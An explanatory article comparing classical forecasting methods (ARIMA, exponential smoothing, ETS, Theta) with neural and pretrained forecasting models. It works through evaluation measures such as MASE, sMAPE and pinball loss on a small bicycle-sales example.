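# ARIMA and exponential smoothing compared with neural forecasting models

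## The forecasting task and how forecasts are scored

Time series forecasting uses a quantity's past values to predict its future ones, such as next quarter's sales, tomorrow's electricity demand, or the number of flu cases in three weeks. For about half a century, forecasters have mostly used two families of statistical model, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which usually work on one series at a time and fit a handful of parameters to it. Neural networks fit thousands or millions of parameters and learn from many series at once, and in the past few years some have become available already trained. Whether they predict better than the statistical models depends on the data and, more than a newcomer might expect, on how the forecasts are scored.

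A time series is a list of measurements of the same thing, taken at regular intervals and kept in order. Here is an invented one, the number of bicycles that a small shop sells each month:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 22 | 30 | 38 | 46 | 50 | 48 | 44 | 36 | 28 | 22 | 26 |
| Year 2 | 24 | 25 | 35 | 42 | 49 | 55 | 53 | 47 | 41 | 31 | 26 | 30 |
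| Year 3 | 26 | 28 | 39 | | | | | | | | | |

Suppose a forecaster is working at the end of Year 2. The 24 monthly sales figures known by then are the training history, the only data a model may learn from, and the last of them marks the forecast origin. The forecaster predicts the shop's sales for the held-out period, January to March of Year 3, without seeing the actual figures, and then compares the predictions with them. The horizon is the number of future steps to forecast, here three.

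Sales peak every June and fall every winter. Forecasters call such a repeating pattern seasonality, and its length is the seasonal period, *m*, which is 12 for these monthly figures and often 7 for daily ones. Sales in each month of Year 2 were also higher than in the same month of Year 1, by four bicycles on average. A long-run movement like this is called a trend. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that neither term has a precise formal definition. In practice, people use "trend" to mean a smoothed version of the series.

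### The contenders

The simplest forecasts require no fitting. The naive forecast repeats the last known value, so for the shop it is 30, 30, 30. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season of the last cycle, which gives 24, 25, 35. A third rule, Naive2, removes the seasonal pattern, carries the last adjusted value forward and puts the pattern back. The naive forecast is the best possible for a random walk, in which every value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise. Hewamalage and colleagues name stock prices and wind speed among the series that are close to random walks. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023), in *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of their textbook on demand forecasting, say the seasonal naive forecast is optimal when each value equals the one a full cycle earlier plus noise.

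Classical models fit a small formula to the history. ARIMA predicts a series as a weighted sum of its past values and past forecast errors. If necessary, it first replaces the values with their changes from one step to the next. ARMA is the same model without that replacement. Exponential smoothing keeps running estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern, and adjusts them slightly with each new observation. The modern family of exponential smoothing models is called ETS, for error, trend and season. The Theta method, which is closely related to exponential smoothing with a steady drift, also counts as classical here.

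A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable weights. In training, a computer repeatedly feeds the network stretches of history, compares its output with the values that followed, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The network can learn trends and seasonal patterns without anyone writing them into the formula, but it generally needs many examples. The bicycle shop has only 24 numbers, while TimesFM-3, a forecasting network that Google released in August 2026, has about 330 million weights.

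A forecasting model can be fitted to one series or to many together. A local model has parameters fitted separately to each series, so a retailer with 10,000 products ends up with 10,000 small models. Classical methods usually work this way, as Smyl (2020) notes in contrasting them with his own part-neural method, which won a large forecasting contest in 2018. A global model has one set of parameters learned from all the series, an approach also called cross-learning. When it forecasts one product, it may take only that product's past sales as input, but the other products have already influenced its weights. Local and global models do not correspond exactly to classical and neural ones, since one can train a small network on a single long series or fit one autoregression (a weighted sum of past values) to thousands of series. A comparison that changes both the type of method and whether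 it is local or global cannot show which change made the difference.

Pretrained models, also called time-series foundation models, extend the global idea. Their developers train one large network on a huge collection of series from many fields, and users then apply it to their own series. A forecast is zero-shot if the model was not trained or tuned on the series being forecast. The shop's owner would pass in the 24 numbers and get a forecast back without changing any of the network's weights.

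### Why the test data stay hidden

A flexible enough model can reproduce its training history almost perfectly, including the noise, and still forecast badly. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2018), in the *Evaluating forecast accuracy* section of their standard textbook, therefore advise judging a model only on data that was not used to fit it. The simplest test uses a fixed origin, as in the bicycle example. With a rolling origin, the tester reveals January's data, makes a new forecast, reveals February's data, and so on. This gives more forecasts to score and makes the result depend less on one lucky or unlucky quarter, but it also creates more chances for leakage, where information from the future gets into the training data.

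Even an honest researcher who has the actual values can try twenty settings and report the one that did best. Forecasting competitions prevent this by withholding those values. The organisers publish the histories of many series, collect forecasts from entrants, and score them all with the same measure, usually alongside simple benchmarks such as the naive rules. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) compares these events to laboratory experiments in the physical sciences. The best known are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since the early 1980s. A competition can also run live, on events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot leak, but everyone has to wait for the results and the competition is far more work to run.

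Hidden contest data are a less reliable test for pretrained models. The data become public once a contest ends, so the training data of a network built years later may include the same months used to test it.

Checking a forecast only on the products that turned out to sell best and worst will make even a good forecast look biased. The best sellers are partly products that got lucky, so the forecast will look too low for them, and too high for the worst sellers. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) traces this apparent bias to the selection itself.

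### Scores for a single predicted value

Here $y_{T+h}$ is the actual value $h$ steps after the end of a history of length $T$, $\hat y_{T+h}$ is its forecast, and $H$ is the horizon. The shop sold 26, 28 and 39 bicycles in the held-out months. Seasonal naive forecast 24, 25 and 35, so it missed by 2, 3 and 4, and its mean absolute error was 3 bicycles. That number is enough for one series but not for many, because an error of 3 is trivial for a chain that sells 2,000 a month, and the largest series would dominate a plain average. The common scores therefore remove the units.

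The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value:

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{100\%}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{2\,|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|+|\hat y_{T+h}|}$$

Seasonal naive scores about 10% on the shop. Lower is better for this and every other error score below. Despite its name, the measure is not symmetric. In *Error measures*, another chapter of their textbook, Kolassa and colleagues show that when actual demand is 10, a forecast of 9 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 11 scores only 9.5%. If the actual value is zero, every positive forecast scores 200%, whether it is 1 or 1,000.

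Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, as a replacement. It divides the forecast's mean absolute error by the error that a naive rule makes inside the training history. With $e_h=y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}$ for the miss at step $h$, the formula is

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|e_h|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{i=1}^{T-m}|y_{i+m}-y_i|}$$

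For seasonal data the naive rule is seasonal naive; for data without a season, $m=1$ and it is the plain one. In the shop's case the bottom line compares each month of Year 2 with the same month of Year 1. The twelve differences are 4, 3, 5, 4, 3, 5, 5, 3, 5, 3, 4 and 4, which add up to 48, so the denominator is 48/12 = 4. The rest is quick:

| Forecast | Jan, Feb, Mar | Misses | Mean absolute error | MASE |
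|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 30, 30, 30 | 4, 2, 9 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Seasonal naive | 24, 25, 35 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Seasonal naive plus the average yearly rise of 4 | 28, 29, 39 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

A MASE above 1 often does not mean that a method is worse than the naive forecast. For a series without a season, the denominator is the average error of naive forecasts one step ahead, while the numerator may include forecasts many steps ahead, which are harder. Kolassa and colleagues cite competitive methods that scored 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data. The denominator can also be unreliable when the history is short. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, a simulation study of TimesFM-3 and classical models, generated seasonal series of 24 months, the same length as the shop's. The denominator's standard deviation across these series was a third of its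 mean, compared with 9% of the mean for series of 200 months.

The M4, the contest of 2018, combined both measures. Its ranking of point forecasts, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, used the overall weighted average, OWA:

$$\text{OWA}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right)$$

Naive2 scores exactly 1 by construction. A method whose sMAPE is 80% of Naive2's and whose MASE is 90% of Naive2's gets 0.85.

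### How the score can pick the winner

A spare part sells nothing in seven months out of ten and five units in each of the other three, in no predictable order, so it averages 1.5 units a month. Should the forecast be 1.5 or zero?

Suppose a monthly series is 0 in seven months out of ten and 5 in the other three. Under absolute error, the best constant forecast is 0, which misses by 5 in three months and has a mean absolute error of 1.5. A constant forecast of 1.5 misses by 1.5 in seven months and by 3.5 in three, so its mean absolute error is 2.1. Under squared error, the forecast of 1.5 is better, with a mean squared error of 5.25 compared with 7.5 for the forecast of 0.

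The median minimizes average absolute error, and the mean minimizes average squared error. Raising a forecast slightly increases its absolute error for every outcome below it and reduces the error by the same amount for every outcome above it, so the average is lowest when half the outcomes lie on each side. For squared error, setting the derivative of the average of $(y-f)^2$ to zero gives $f$ equal to the mean of $y$. The mean and median are equal when outcomes are distributed symmetrically, but they can differ greatly for intermittent demand. If a spare part has no sales in most periods, its median demand is zero, and a shop that follows the MASE-optimal forecast will never stock it.

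Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested this case on simulated sales with about 70% zeros. An all-zero forecast had a MASE between 0.668 and 0.718, depending on the length of the history, and beat every real method in the comparison. The plain average of past sales scored 0.924 to 0.975. The plain average did better on the squared-error version of the score, with 0.692 to 0.744 against 0.785 to 0.825 for the all-zero forecast. TimesFM-3's standard output, a median, did well on MASE and poorly on squared error. The pattern reversed when the researchers averaged the same network's predicted quantiles to approximate a mean.

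That squared-error version is the root mean squared scaled error, RMSSE, which Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, define as follows, with $e_h$ again standing for the miss at step $h$:

$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}e_h^2}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

The organizers of the M5, a contest to forecast Walmart's daily sales, chose a measure based on squared errors because most of the series contained many days without a sale and the aim was to forecast average sales. Because the errors are squared, a few large misses can dominate the result.

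The choice of error measure matters in training as well as in scoring. A network trained to minimise absolute error learns to predict medians. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that score every model by absolute error but train only the new model to minimise it, while its rivals minimise squared error. Part of the new model's lead in such comparisons comes from this mismatch.

### Scores for quantiles and intervals

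A shop that decides how much to stock needs more than a middle value. It might want the 90% quantile, the level that sales should stay below nine times in ten. Absolute error rewards the median because it charges equally for misses in both directions, and unequal charges reward other quantiles. This is the idea of the pinball loss. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, and an outcome $y$, it is

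$$L_\tau(y,q)=\max\{\tau\,(y-q),\;(1-\tau)\,(q-y)\}$$

If the forecast for the 90% quantile is 45 bicycles and the shop sells 50, the loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If it sells 40, the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Because the loss weights undershooting nine times as heavily as overshooting, its average is lowest when sales exceed the forecast one time in ten. At $\tau=0.5$ the loss is half the absolute error. To score a range of possible outcomes, researchers average the loss over several quantiles and all steps of the horizon. Dividing this average by the denominator of MASE makes it comparable between series; Ebrahim and El-Kotory do this with nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%.

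Two quantiles make a prediction interval. An 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, and its coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of outcomes inside their intervals}}{\text{number of intervals}}$$

Coverage should be close to the stated level, but checking this takes a fair number of forecasts. Kolassa and colleagues calculate that if 90 of 100 outcomes fall inside 95% intervals, the shortfall is just large enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Coverage also ignores width. A forecaster could achieve 80% coverage with useless intervals by repeatedly issuing four absurdly wide ones and then one absurdly narrow one. The pinball loss would penalize these intervals because it increases with the distance between each quantile forecast and the outcome.

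## How ARIMA and exponential smoothing produce a forecast

ARIMA and exponential smoothing both forecast a series by applying a short formula to its past values, one observation at a time. Exponential smoothing describes the trend and seasonality of the series, while ARIMA describes its autocorrelations, or how strongly each value correlates with earlier ones. *ARIMA models*, a chapter in a later edition of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's OTexts textbook, treats the two approaches as complementary. Some models belong to both families.

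### Predicting from past values

The simplest autoregression, AR(1), predicts a series from its last value alone:

$$y_t=\mu+\phi\,(y_{t-1}-\mu)+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the long-run mean, $\phi$ is a fixed coefficient, and $\varepsilon_t$ is white noise, a random error with no correlation to earlier errors. Take a coefficient of 0.7, a mean of 100 and a last value of 110. The series is 10 above its mean, and 70% of that gap survives each step:

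$$100+0.7\times10=107,\qquad 100+0.7\times7=104.9,\qquad 100+0.7\times4.9\approx103.4$$

The forecast $h$ steps ahead is $\mu+\phi^h(y_T-\mu)$. Twelve steps ahead it is 100.1, and the last observation has almost no effect on it. Ebrahim and El-Kotory used the same coefficient and mean for the simplest of the nine artificial processes on which they tested TimesFM-3.

The shape of the forecast depends on the coefficient $\phi$. At $\phi=0$, every forecast is 100. At $\phi=1$, the model becomes a random walk and gives the naive forecast, which stays at 110. At $\phi=-0.7$, the forecasts alternate below and above the mean, starting with 93, 104.9 and 96.6.

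An autoregression of order $p$ uses the last $p$ values. Textbooks usually fold the mean into a constant $c$, which for the example above is 100 × (1 − 0.7) = 30:

$$y_t=c+\phi_1y_{t-1}+\phi_2y_{t-2}+\dots+\phi_py_{t-p}+\varepsilon_t$$

Two lags are enough to produce cycles. One of the examples in OTexts is $y_t=8+1.3y_{t-1}-0.7y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$, which has a mean of 20. If the last two values were 22 and 24, the next four forecasts are 23.8, 22.1, 20.1 and 18.7, so the forecasts fall below the mean instead of levelling off at it. The British statistician Udny Yule invented autoregression to model cycles. In 1927 he fitted one with two lags to the yearly number of sunspots, which rises and falls in a slightly irregular cycle of about eleven years.

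### Predicting from past errors

The second ingredient of ARMA is the moving-average term, a weighted sum of recent forecast errors:

$$y_t=c+\varepsilon_t+\theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1}+\dots+\theta_q\varepsilon_{t-q}$$

The moving-average terms in ARIMA have little to do with the moving averages that people use to smooth a chart. Suppose a model has one such term, with a constant of 20 and a coefficient of 0.8. Its first forecast is 20, because there is no earlier error to use. The actual value is 22, an error of 2, so the next forecast is 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 21.6. The next actual value is 21, which is 0.6 below the forecast, so the following forecast is 20 − 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 19.5. Forecasts further ahead are all 20, because the model uses only the previous step's error, and future errors are unknown and so set to zero.

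Nobody observes these errors directly. The computer has to recover them by forecasting its way through the history, as in the example.

An ARMA(*p*,*q*) model contains both kinds of term:

$$y_t=c+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i\,y_{t-i}+\varepsilon_t+\sum_{j=1}^{q}\theta_j\,\varepsilon_{t-j}$$

Combining autoregressive and moving-average terms can reduce the number of coefficients a model needs. A moving-average model with the single coefficient 0.8 is equivalent to an autoregression with infinitely many coefficients (0.8, −0.64, 0.512 and so on), and an AR(1) is equivalent to an infinitely long moving average. A short ARMA model can therefore replace a long model of either pure type. In an OTexts example, an ARMA model fitted to Egypt's yearly exports from 1960 to 2017, as a percentage of GDP, has a constant of 2.56, coefficients of 1.68 and −0.80 for the last two values, and a coefficient of −0.69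 for the last error. Its forecasts cycle towards a long-run mean of about 20% of GDP, with each cycle lasting roughly 18 years. A pure autoregression with four lags fits these data almost as well.

### Differencing

An ARMA forecast normally settles at a fixed mean, so it doesn't suit the bicycle shop, whose sales grow every year. Differencing solves this by replacing the values with their changes, $y'_t=y_t-y_{t-1}$. The forecaster fits an ARMA model to the changes, forecasts future changes, and adds them to the last known value. This summing reverses the differencing, and statisticians call it integration, which is the "I" in ARIMA. In an ARIMA(*p*,*d*,*q*) model, *d* is the number of rounds of differencing. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins brought these pieces together as a family of models in 1970.

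Suppose a series ends with 108 and 110, and each change is on average half the previous one. The last change was 2, so the next three should be 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which gives forecasts of 111, 111.5 and 111.75. The forecasts level off at 112. Unlike the AR(1) forecasts, they do not return to an old mean, because the model has none.

The constant and the number of differences together determine where the forecasts go in the long run:

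| Rounds of differencing | Without a constant | With a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | zero | the mean of the series |
| 1 | a fixed level | a straight line |
| 2 | a straight line | a quadratic curve |

OTexts advises against forecasting with a quadratic curve, and the software for its book does not fit one. Forecasters choose the number of rounds of differencing, *d*, partly with unit-root tests, and almost never need more than two. Unnecessary rounds do harm because they create autocorrelations that were not there before.

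A seasonal difference subtracts the value one full cycle earlier, $y_t-y_{t-m}$. For the bicycle shop, these differences are the yearly increases, which average 4. Treating them as a constant plus noise gives a small seasonal ARIMA model, whose forecasts are the familiar 28, 29 and 39. Another option is to take an ordinary difference after the seasonal one. The forecast is then

$$\hat y_t=y_{t-1}+y_{t-12}-y_{t-13}$$

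For January of Year 3 this is 30 + 24 − 26 = 28, and feeding that forecast back in gives 29 and 39 again. The two models agree here only because the most recent increase, December's, happened to equal the average. If the shop had sold 34 bicycles in December of Year 2, the doubly differenced model would have forecast 32 for January, and its forecast for every later month would also have been four higher.

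Seasonal ARIMA models can also include seasonal autoregressive and moving-average terms. Their notation uses $B$ for a step back of one period, so that $By_t=y_{t-1}$ and $B^{12}y_t$ is the value for the same month last year. A model with one ordinary and one seasonal autoregressive term for monthly data is

$$(1-\phi B)(1-\Phi B^{12})\,y_t=\varepsilon_t$$

Multiplying out the brackets and rearranging gives

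$$y_t=\Phi y_{t-12}+\phi\,(y_{t-1}-\Phi y_{t-13})+\varepsilon_t$$

A simple seasonal ARIMA model starts from the value for the same month a year ago and adds a share of the amount by which last month differed from its own seasonal prediction. The general form is ARIMA(*p*,*d*,*q*)(*P*,*D*,*Q*)ₘ, with capital letters for the seasonal part. For monthly employment in American leisure and hospitality from 2001 to 2019, an automatic search in OTexts selects ARIMA(2,1,0)(1,1,1)₁₂. This model has one ordinary difference, one seasonal difference and four coefficients, and it reproduces the summer peaks and the upward trend.

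### Fitting the coefficients and forecasting further ahead

The usual way to estimate the coefficients is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that would make the observed history most probable. If the errors are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the logarithm of the likelihood is approximately

$$\log L\approx-\frac{T}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t^2$$

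where $e_t$ is the miss of the one-step forecast for time $t$. Making this large is nearly the same as making the sum of squared misses small. The computer tries some coefficients, forecasts its way through the history, adds up the squared misses and adjusts the coefficients until it can do no better. For an AR(1) with a known mean, least squares has a direct solution. If $x_t$ is the distance from the mean, then

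$$\hat\phi=\frac{\sum x_t\,x_{t-1}}{\sum x_{t-1}^2}$$

With a mean of 100 and the values 110, 107 and 105, the distances from the mean are 10, 7 and 5, and the estimate is (7 × 10 + 5 × 7)/(100 + 49), or about 0.70. Models with moving-average terms have no such formula. Different programs search for the estimates in different ways and return slightly different answers, according to OTexts.

A fitted ARIMA model is a formula for forecasting one step ahead. To forecast further, the computer applies the formula repeatedly, using earlier forecasts in place of future values and zeros in place of future errors. Past errors are the differences between actual and forecast values recorded during fitting. If the AR(1) example also has a moving-average coefficient of 0.4, and the last value, 110, was 5 higher than the model had forecast, the next forecast is 100 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 109. The forecast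 after that uses zero for the unknown error, giving 100 + 0.7 × 9 = 106.3, and the one after that is 104.4. The last error enters the formula directly only in the first forecast, but it affects every later forecast through the autoregressive term.

Each forecast step builds on the one before, so a slightly wrong coefficient can cause a small error one step ahead and a much larger one twelve steps ahead. The fitting procedure uses only one-step errors, even when the user wants a forecast for next year.

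An ARIMA model's point forecasts are sometimes close to those of a much simpler model. For the exports of the Central African Republic, OTexts selects an ARIMA(3,1,0) model. Its forecasts look very similar to those of a random walk, but its prediction intervals are much narrower.

### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing began as a practical rule, and a statistical model for it came much later. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces it to Robert G. Brown, who tracked submarines as an analyst for the US Navy in 1944. A mechanical computer used Brown's rule to estimate a submarine's speed and the angle at which a destroyer should fire depth charges. In the 1950s Brown adapted the rule to forecast demand for spare parts. The Navy adopted the rule throughout its inventory systems because it needed less stored data than a moving average.

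Simple exponential smoothing stores one number per series, the level $\ell_t$, and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+\alpha\,(y_t-\ell_{t-1})$$

The smoothing weight $\alpha$ normally lies between 0 and 1, so the new level is a weighted average of the observation, with weight $\alpha$, and the old level, with weight $1-\alpha$. If the level is 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, an observation of 110 is 10 above the level and raises it by 3, to 103. If the next observation is 104, it is 1 above the new level and raises it by 0.3, to 103.3. The forecast for every later period is then 103.3.

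Putting the two updates together shows where the name comes from:

$$103.3=0.3\times104+0.21\times110+0.49\times100$$

In this example of simple exponential smoothing, the latest observation has a weight of 0.3 and the one before it has 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With a longer history, the next would have 0.147, as each step into the past multiplies the weight by 0.7. Giving the latest observation a weight of 1 produces the naive forecast, which repeats that observation, while a weight of 0 keeps the level at its starting value.

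If a series has a mean of 100 and has just reached 110, the AR(1) model above forecasts a return to 100. Simple smoothing forecasts a flat line at the latest smoothed level, because it doesn't include a long-run mean.

### Trend and season

Charles Holt, who worked independently of Brown and also with Navy funding, added a second running estimate, the trend $b_t$. The forecast for the next period is the level plus the trend, and the miss $e_t$ corrects both:

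$$\begin{aligned}e_t&=y_t-(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})\\ \ell_t&=\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}+\alpha e_t\\ b_t&=b_{t-1}+\beta e_t\end{aligned}$$

With a level of 100 and a trend of 2, the forecast is 102. If the actual value is 107, the forecast error is 5. With weights of 0.3 for the level and 0.1 for the trend, the new level is 102 + 0.3 × 5 = 103.5 and the new trend is 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5. The next forecasts are therefore 106, 108.5, 111 and so on in a straight line.

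Few things grow in a straight line for long. Gardner and McKenzie's damped trend, from 1985, multiplies the trend by a factor $\phi$ below 1 at each step, so the line bends and eventually becomes flat:

$$\hat y_{T+h}=\ell_T+(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,b_T$$

From the same level of 103.5 and trend of 2.5, a damping factor of 0.9 gives forecasts of 105.8, 107.8 and 109.6 for the next three steps. The damped forecast never exceeds 126, whereas Holt's line passes that value at the tenth step. Gardner found in 2005 that applying a damped trend to every series was still hard to beat.

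Holt also devised a seasonal version in a Navy memorandum of 1957, which remained unpublished until 2004. Peter Winters tested it on real data in 1960, and forecasters have called it the Holt–Winters method ever since. It keeps an estimate $s$ for each season of the cycle and updates one of them per period. In the additive version the forecast for the next period is level plus trend plus season, and the miss corrects all three:

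$$\begin{aligned}e_t&=y_t-(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}+s_{t-m})\\ \ell_t&=\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}+\alpha e_t\\ b_t&=b_{t-1}+\beta e_t\\ s_t&=s_{t-m}+\gamma e_t\end{aligned}$$

Fitting a straight line plus monthly averages to the bicycle shop's first two years of sales gives a level of 40 in the last December, a trend of a third of a bicycle a month and a January effect of −12.3. Adding these gives a January forecast of 28. The shop sells 26, two fewer than forecast. The weights for the level, trend and January effect are 0.3, 0.01 and 0.2, and each sets the fraction of the miss that is added to that component. The level becomes 39.7 instead of 40.3, the trend hardly changes and the January effect falls to −12.7. The February forecast drops from 29.5 to 28.9. The new January effect is first used in the forecast for the following January.

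The multiplicative version stores each seasonal effect as a factor, so January might be 30% below the level instead of 12 bicycles below it. The additive version suits series whose seasonal swings stay about the same size, according to the textbook's section *Holt-Winters’ seasonal method*. If the shop's sales doubled and the gap between June and January doubled too, the multiplicative version would fit better.

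Because only one seasonal effect is updated at a time, the effects drift away from their initial average of zero, and the level drifts the opposite way. Gardner reports that these errors cancel in the additive method, so the forecasts are unaffected. Anyone who wants to interpret the level or the seasonal effects separately should correct them first.

### From smoothing rules to ETS models

The rules so far produce a single number without probabilities, so there is no likelihood to maximise and no principled prediction interval. Many statisticians therefore dismissed exponential smoothing as ad hoc. In *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing* (2008), Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues describe papers by Ord, Koehler and Snyder (1997) and Hyndman, Koehler, Snyder and Grose (2002) as decisive in changing this.

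The step is small. Simple smoothing already splits each observation into the old level and a miss. Assume that the misses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the rule becomes a model of how the data arise:

$$\begin{aligned}y_t&=\ell_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t\\ \ell_t&=\ell_{t-1}+\alpha\varepsilon_t\end{aligned}$$

Statisticians call this a state-space model because hidden states (here the level) evolve over time and generate the observations. The same random error appears in both equations. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* gives the corresponding equations for Holt's method, which are the ones above with $\varepsilon_t$ in place of $e_t$.

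Each smoothing rule has a second model, in which the errors are relative. For simple smoothing it is

$$y_t=(1+\varepsilon_t)\,\ell_{t-1},\qquad \ell_t=(1+\alpha\varepsilon_t)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

An observation of 110 at a level of 100 is now an error of 10%, and with a weight of 0.3 the level rises by 3%, to 103 as before. The same weights give the same forecasts, but the uncertainty differs. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5%, a forecast typically misses by 5 when the level is 100 and by 10 when it is 200.

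The three letters after ETS give the types of error, trend and seasonality, in that order. Errors are additive (A) or multiplicative (M). The trend is absent (N), additive (A) or damped (A with a subscript d), and seasonality is absent, additive or multiplicative. Simple smoothing with additive errors is ETS(A,N,N), and additive Holt–Winters is ETS(A,A,A). These options give 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 models. OTexts' *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* traces the grid of trends and seasonality to Carl Pegels in 1969, and others have since added to it.

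Fitting an ETS model means estimating its smoothing weights, any damping factor, and the initial level, trend and seasonal effects. Maximum likelihood gives the same estimates as minimising the sum of squared one-step forecast errors when the model's errors are additive, but not when they are multiplicative, as the textbook's section on *Estimation and model selection* explains. The additive-error and multiplicative-error versions of a method therefore tend to have different weights and somewhat different forecasts.

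### The Theta method

Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos introduced the Theta method, the later winner of the M3 competition, in *The theta model* (2000). It pulls a series apart into two artificial series, forecasts each one separately and averages the results. Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016), in *Models for optimising the theta method and their relationship to state space*, set out the standard version in five steps:

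1. Test the series for a seasonal pattern and, if there is one, divide it out.
2. Fit a straight line $A+Bt$ to the adjusted series. Then create a second series that lies twice as far from the line as the data do.
3. Extend the straight line, and forecast the second series with simple exponential smoothing.
4. Average the two forecasts.
5. Multiply the seasonal pattern back in.

The method takes its name from a coefficient $\theta$ that stretches or flattens the curvature of the data:

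$$Z_t(\theta)=\theta y_t+(1-\theta)(A+Bt)$$

Setting $\theta$ to 0 gives the straight line, and setting it to 2 gives the series with doubled deviations. Here is a small example without a season:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 | 103 | 102 | 107 | 108 |
| Straight line, $\theta=0$ | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 |
| Doubled deviations, $\theta=2$ | 100 | 104 | 100 | 108 | 108 |

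The straight line continues to 110, 112 and 114. Simple exponential smoothing of the last row, starting at 100 with a weight of 0.5, ends at a level of 106.25, which is its forecast for all three periods. Averaging the two forecasts gives 108.1, 109.1 and 110.1.

These forecasts rise by 1 each period, half the slope of the line, and that is no accident. Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, found the original description hard to follow, with its several pages of algebra, and proved that its forecasts are equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with a drift. The reason takes only a few lines. Let $\tilde\ell_t$ be the smoothed level of the series with doubled deviations, and let $L_t$ be the average of that level and the straight line:

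$$L_t=\tfrac12\left(\tilde\ell_t+A+Bt\right)$$

Now insert the smoothing rule, $\tilde\ell_t=\alpha Z_t(2)+(1-\alpha)\tilde\ell_{t-1}$, and the definition $Z_t(2)=2y_t-(A+Bt)$. The terms rearrange to

$$L_t=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)\left(L_{t-1}+\tfrac{B}{2}\right)$$

This is simple smoothing of the original data, except that the level moves up by $B/2$ every period. The forecast $h$ steps ahead is $L_T+hB/2$. In the example, the drift $B/2$ is 1. The level starts at 100 and becomes 102, 102.5, 105.25 and then 107.125, so the next forecast is $107.125+1$, or about 108.1, as before.

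The proof shows what the method does, but not why the drift should be half the slope. Gardner knew of no reason to prefer this to any other drift. Fiorucci and colleagues generalise the method by estimating what share of the slope to use. The share is $1-1/\theta$, so $\theta=1$ gives simple exponential smoothing, $\theta=2$ gives the standard method, and very large values give nearly the full slope. Another version refits the straight line at every period.

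The method is also fast. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, timed the standard R functions on 26 years of monthly data. Theta took 8.4 milliseconds per series, ETS 0.45 seconds and ARIMA 1.1 seconds. The ETS and ARIMA times include an automatic search for the best model.

### Where the families meet and part

Simple exponential smoothing is an ARIMA model under another name. Its state-space form has $y_t=\ell_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$ and, one period earlier, $y_{t-1}=\ell_{t-2}+\varepsilon_{t-1}$. Subtracting one from the other, and using the fact that the level changed by $\alpha\varepsilon_{t-1}$ in between, gives

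$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\varepsilon_t-(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

This is ARIMA(0,1,1), which has one difference and one moving-average term, with $\theta_1=\alpha-1$. In the smoothing example, the last observation was 104 and the last forecast error was 1. The ARIMA formula gives a forecast of 104 − 0.7 × 1 = 103.3, the same as exponential smoothing.

The trend methods work out similarly, and OTexts lists the matching coefficients:

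| Smoothing method | ETS model | ARIMA model | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | $\phi_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing | ETS(A,N,N) | ARIMA(0,1,1) | $\alpha-1$ | none | none |
| Holt's trend | ETS(A,A,N) | ARIMA(0,2,2) | $\alpha+\beta-2$ | $1-\alpha$ | none |
| Damped trend | ETS(A,A$_d$,N) | ARIMA(1,1,2) | $\alpha+\phi\beta-1-\phi$ | $(1-\alpha)\phi$ | $\phi$ |

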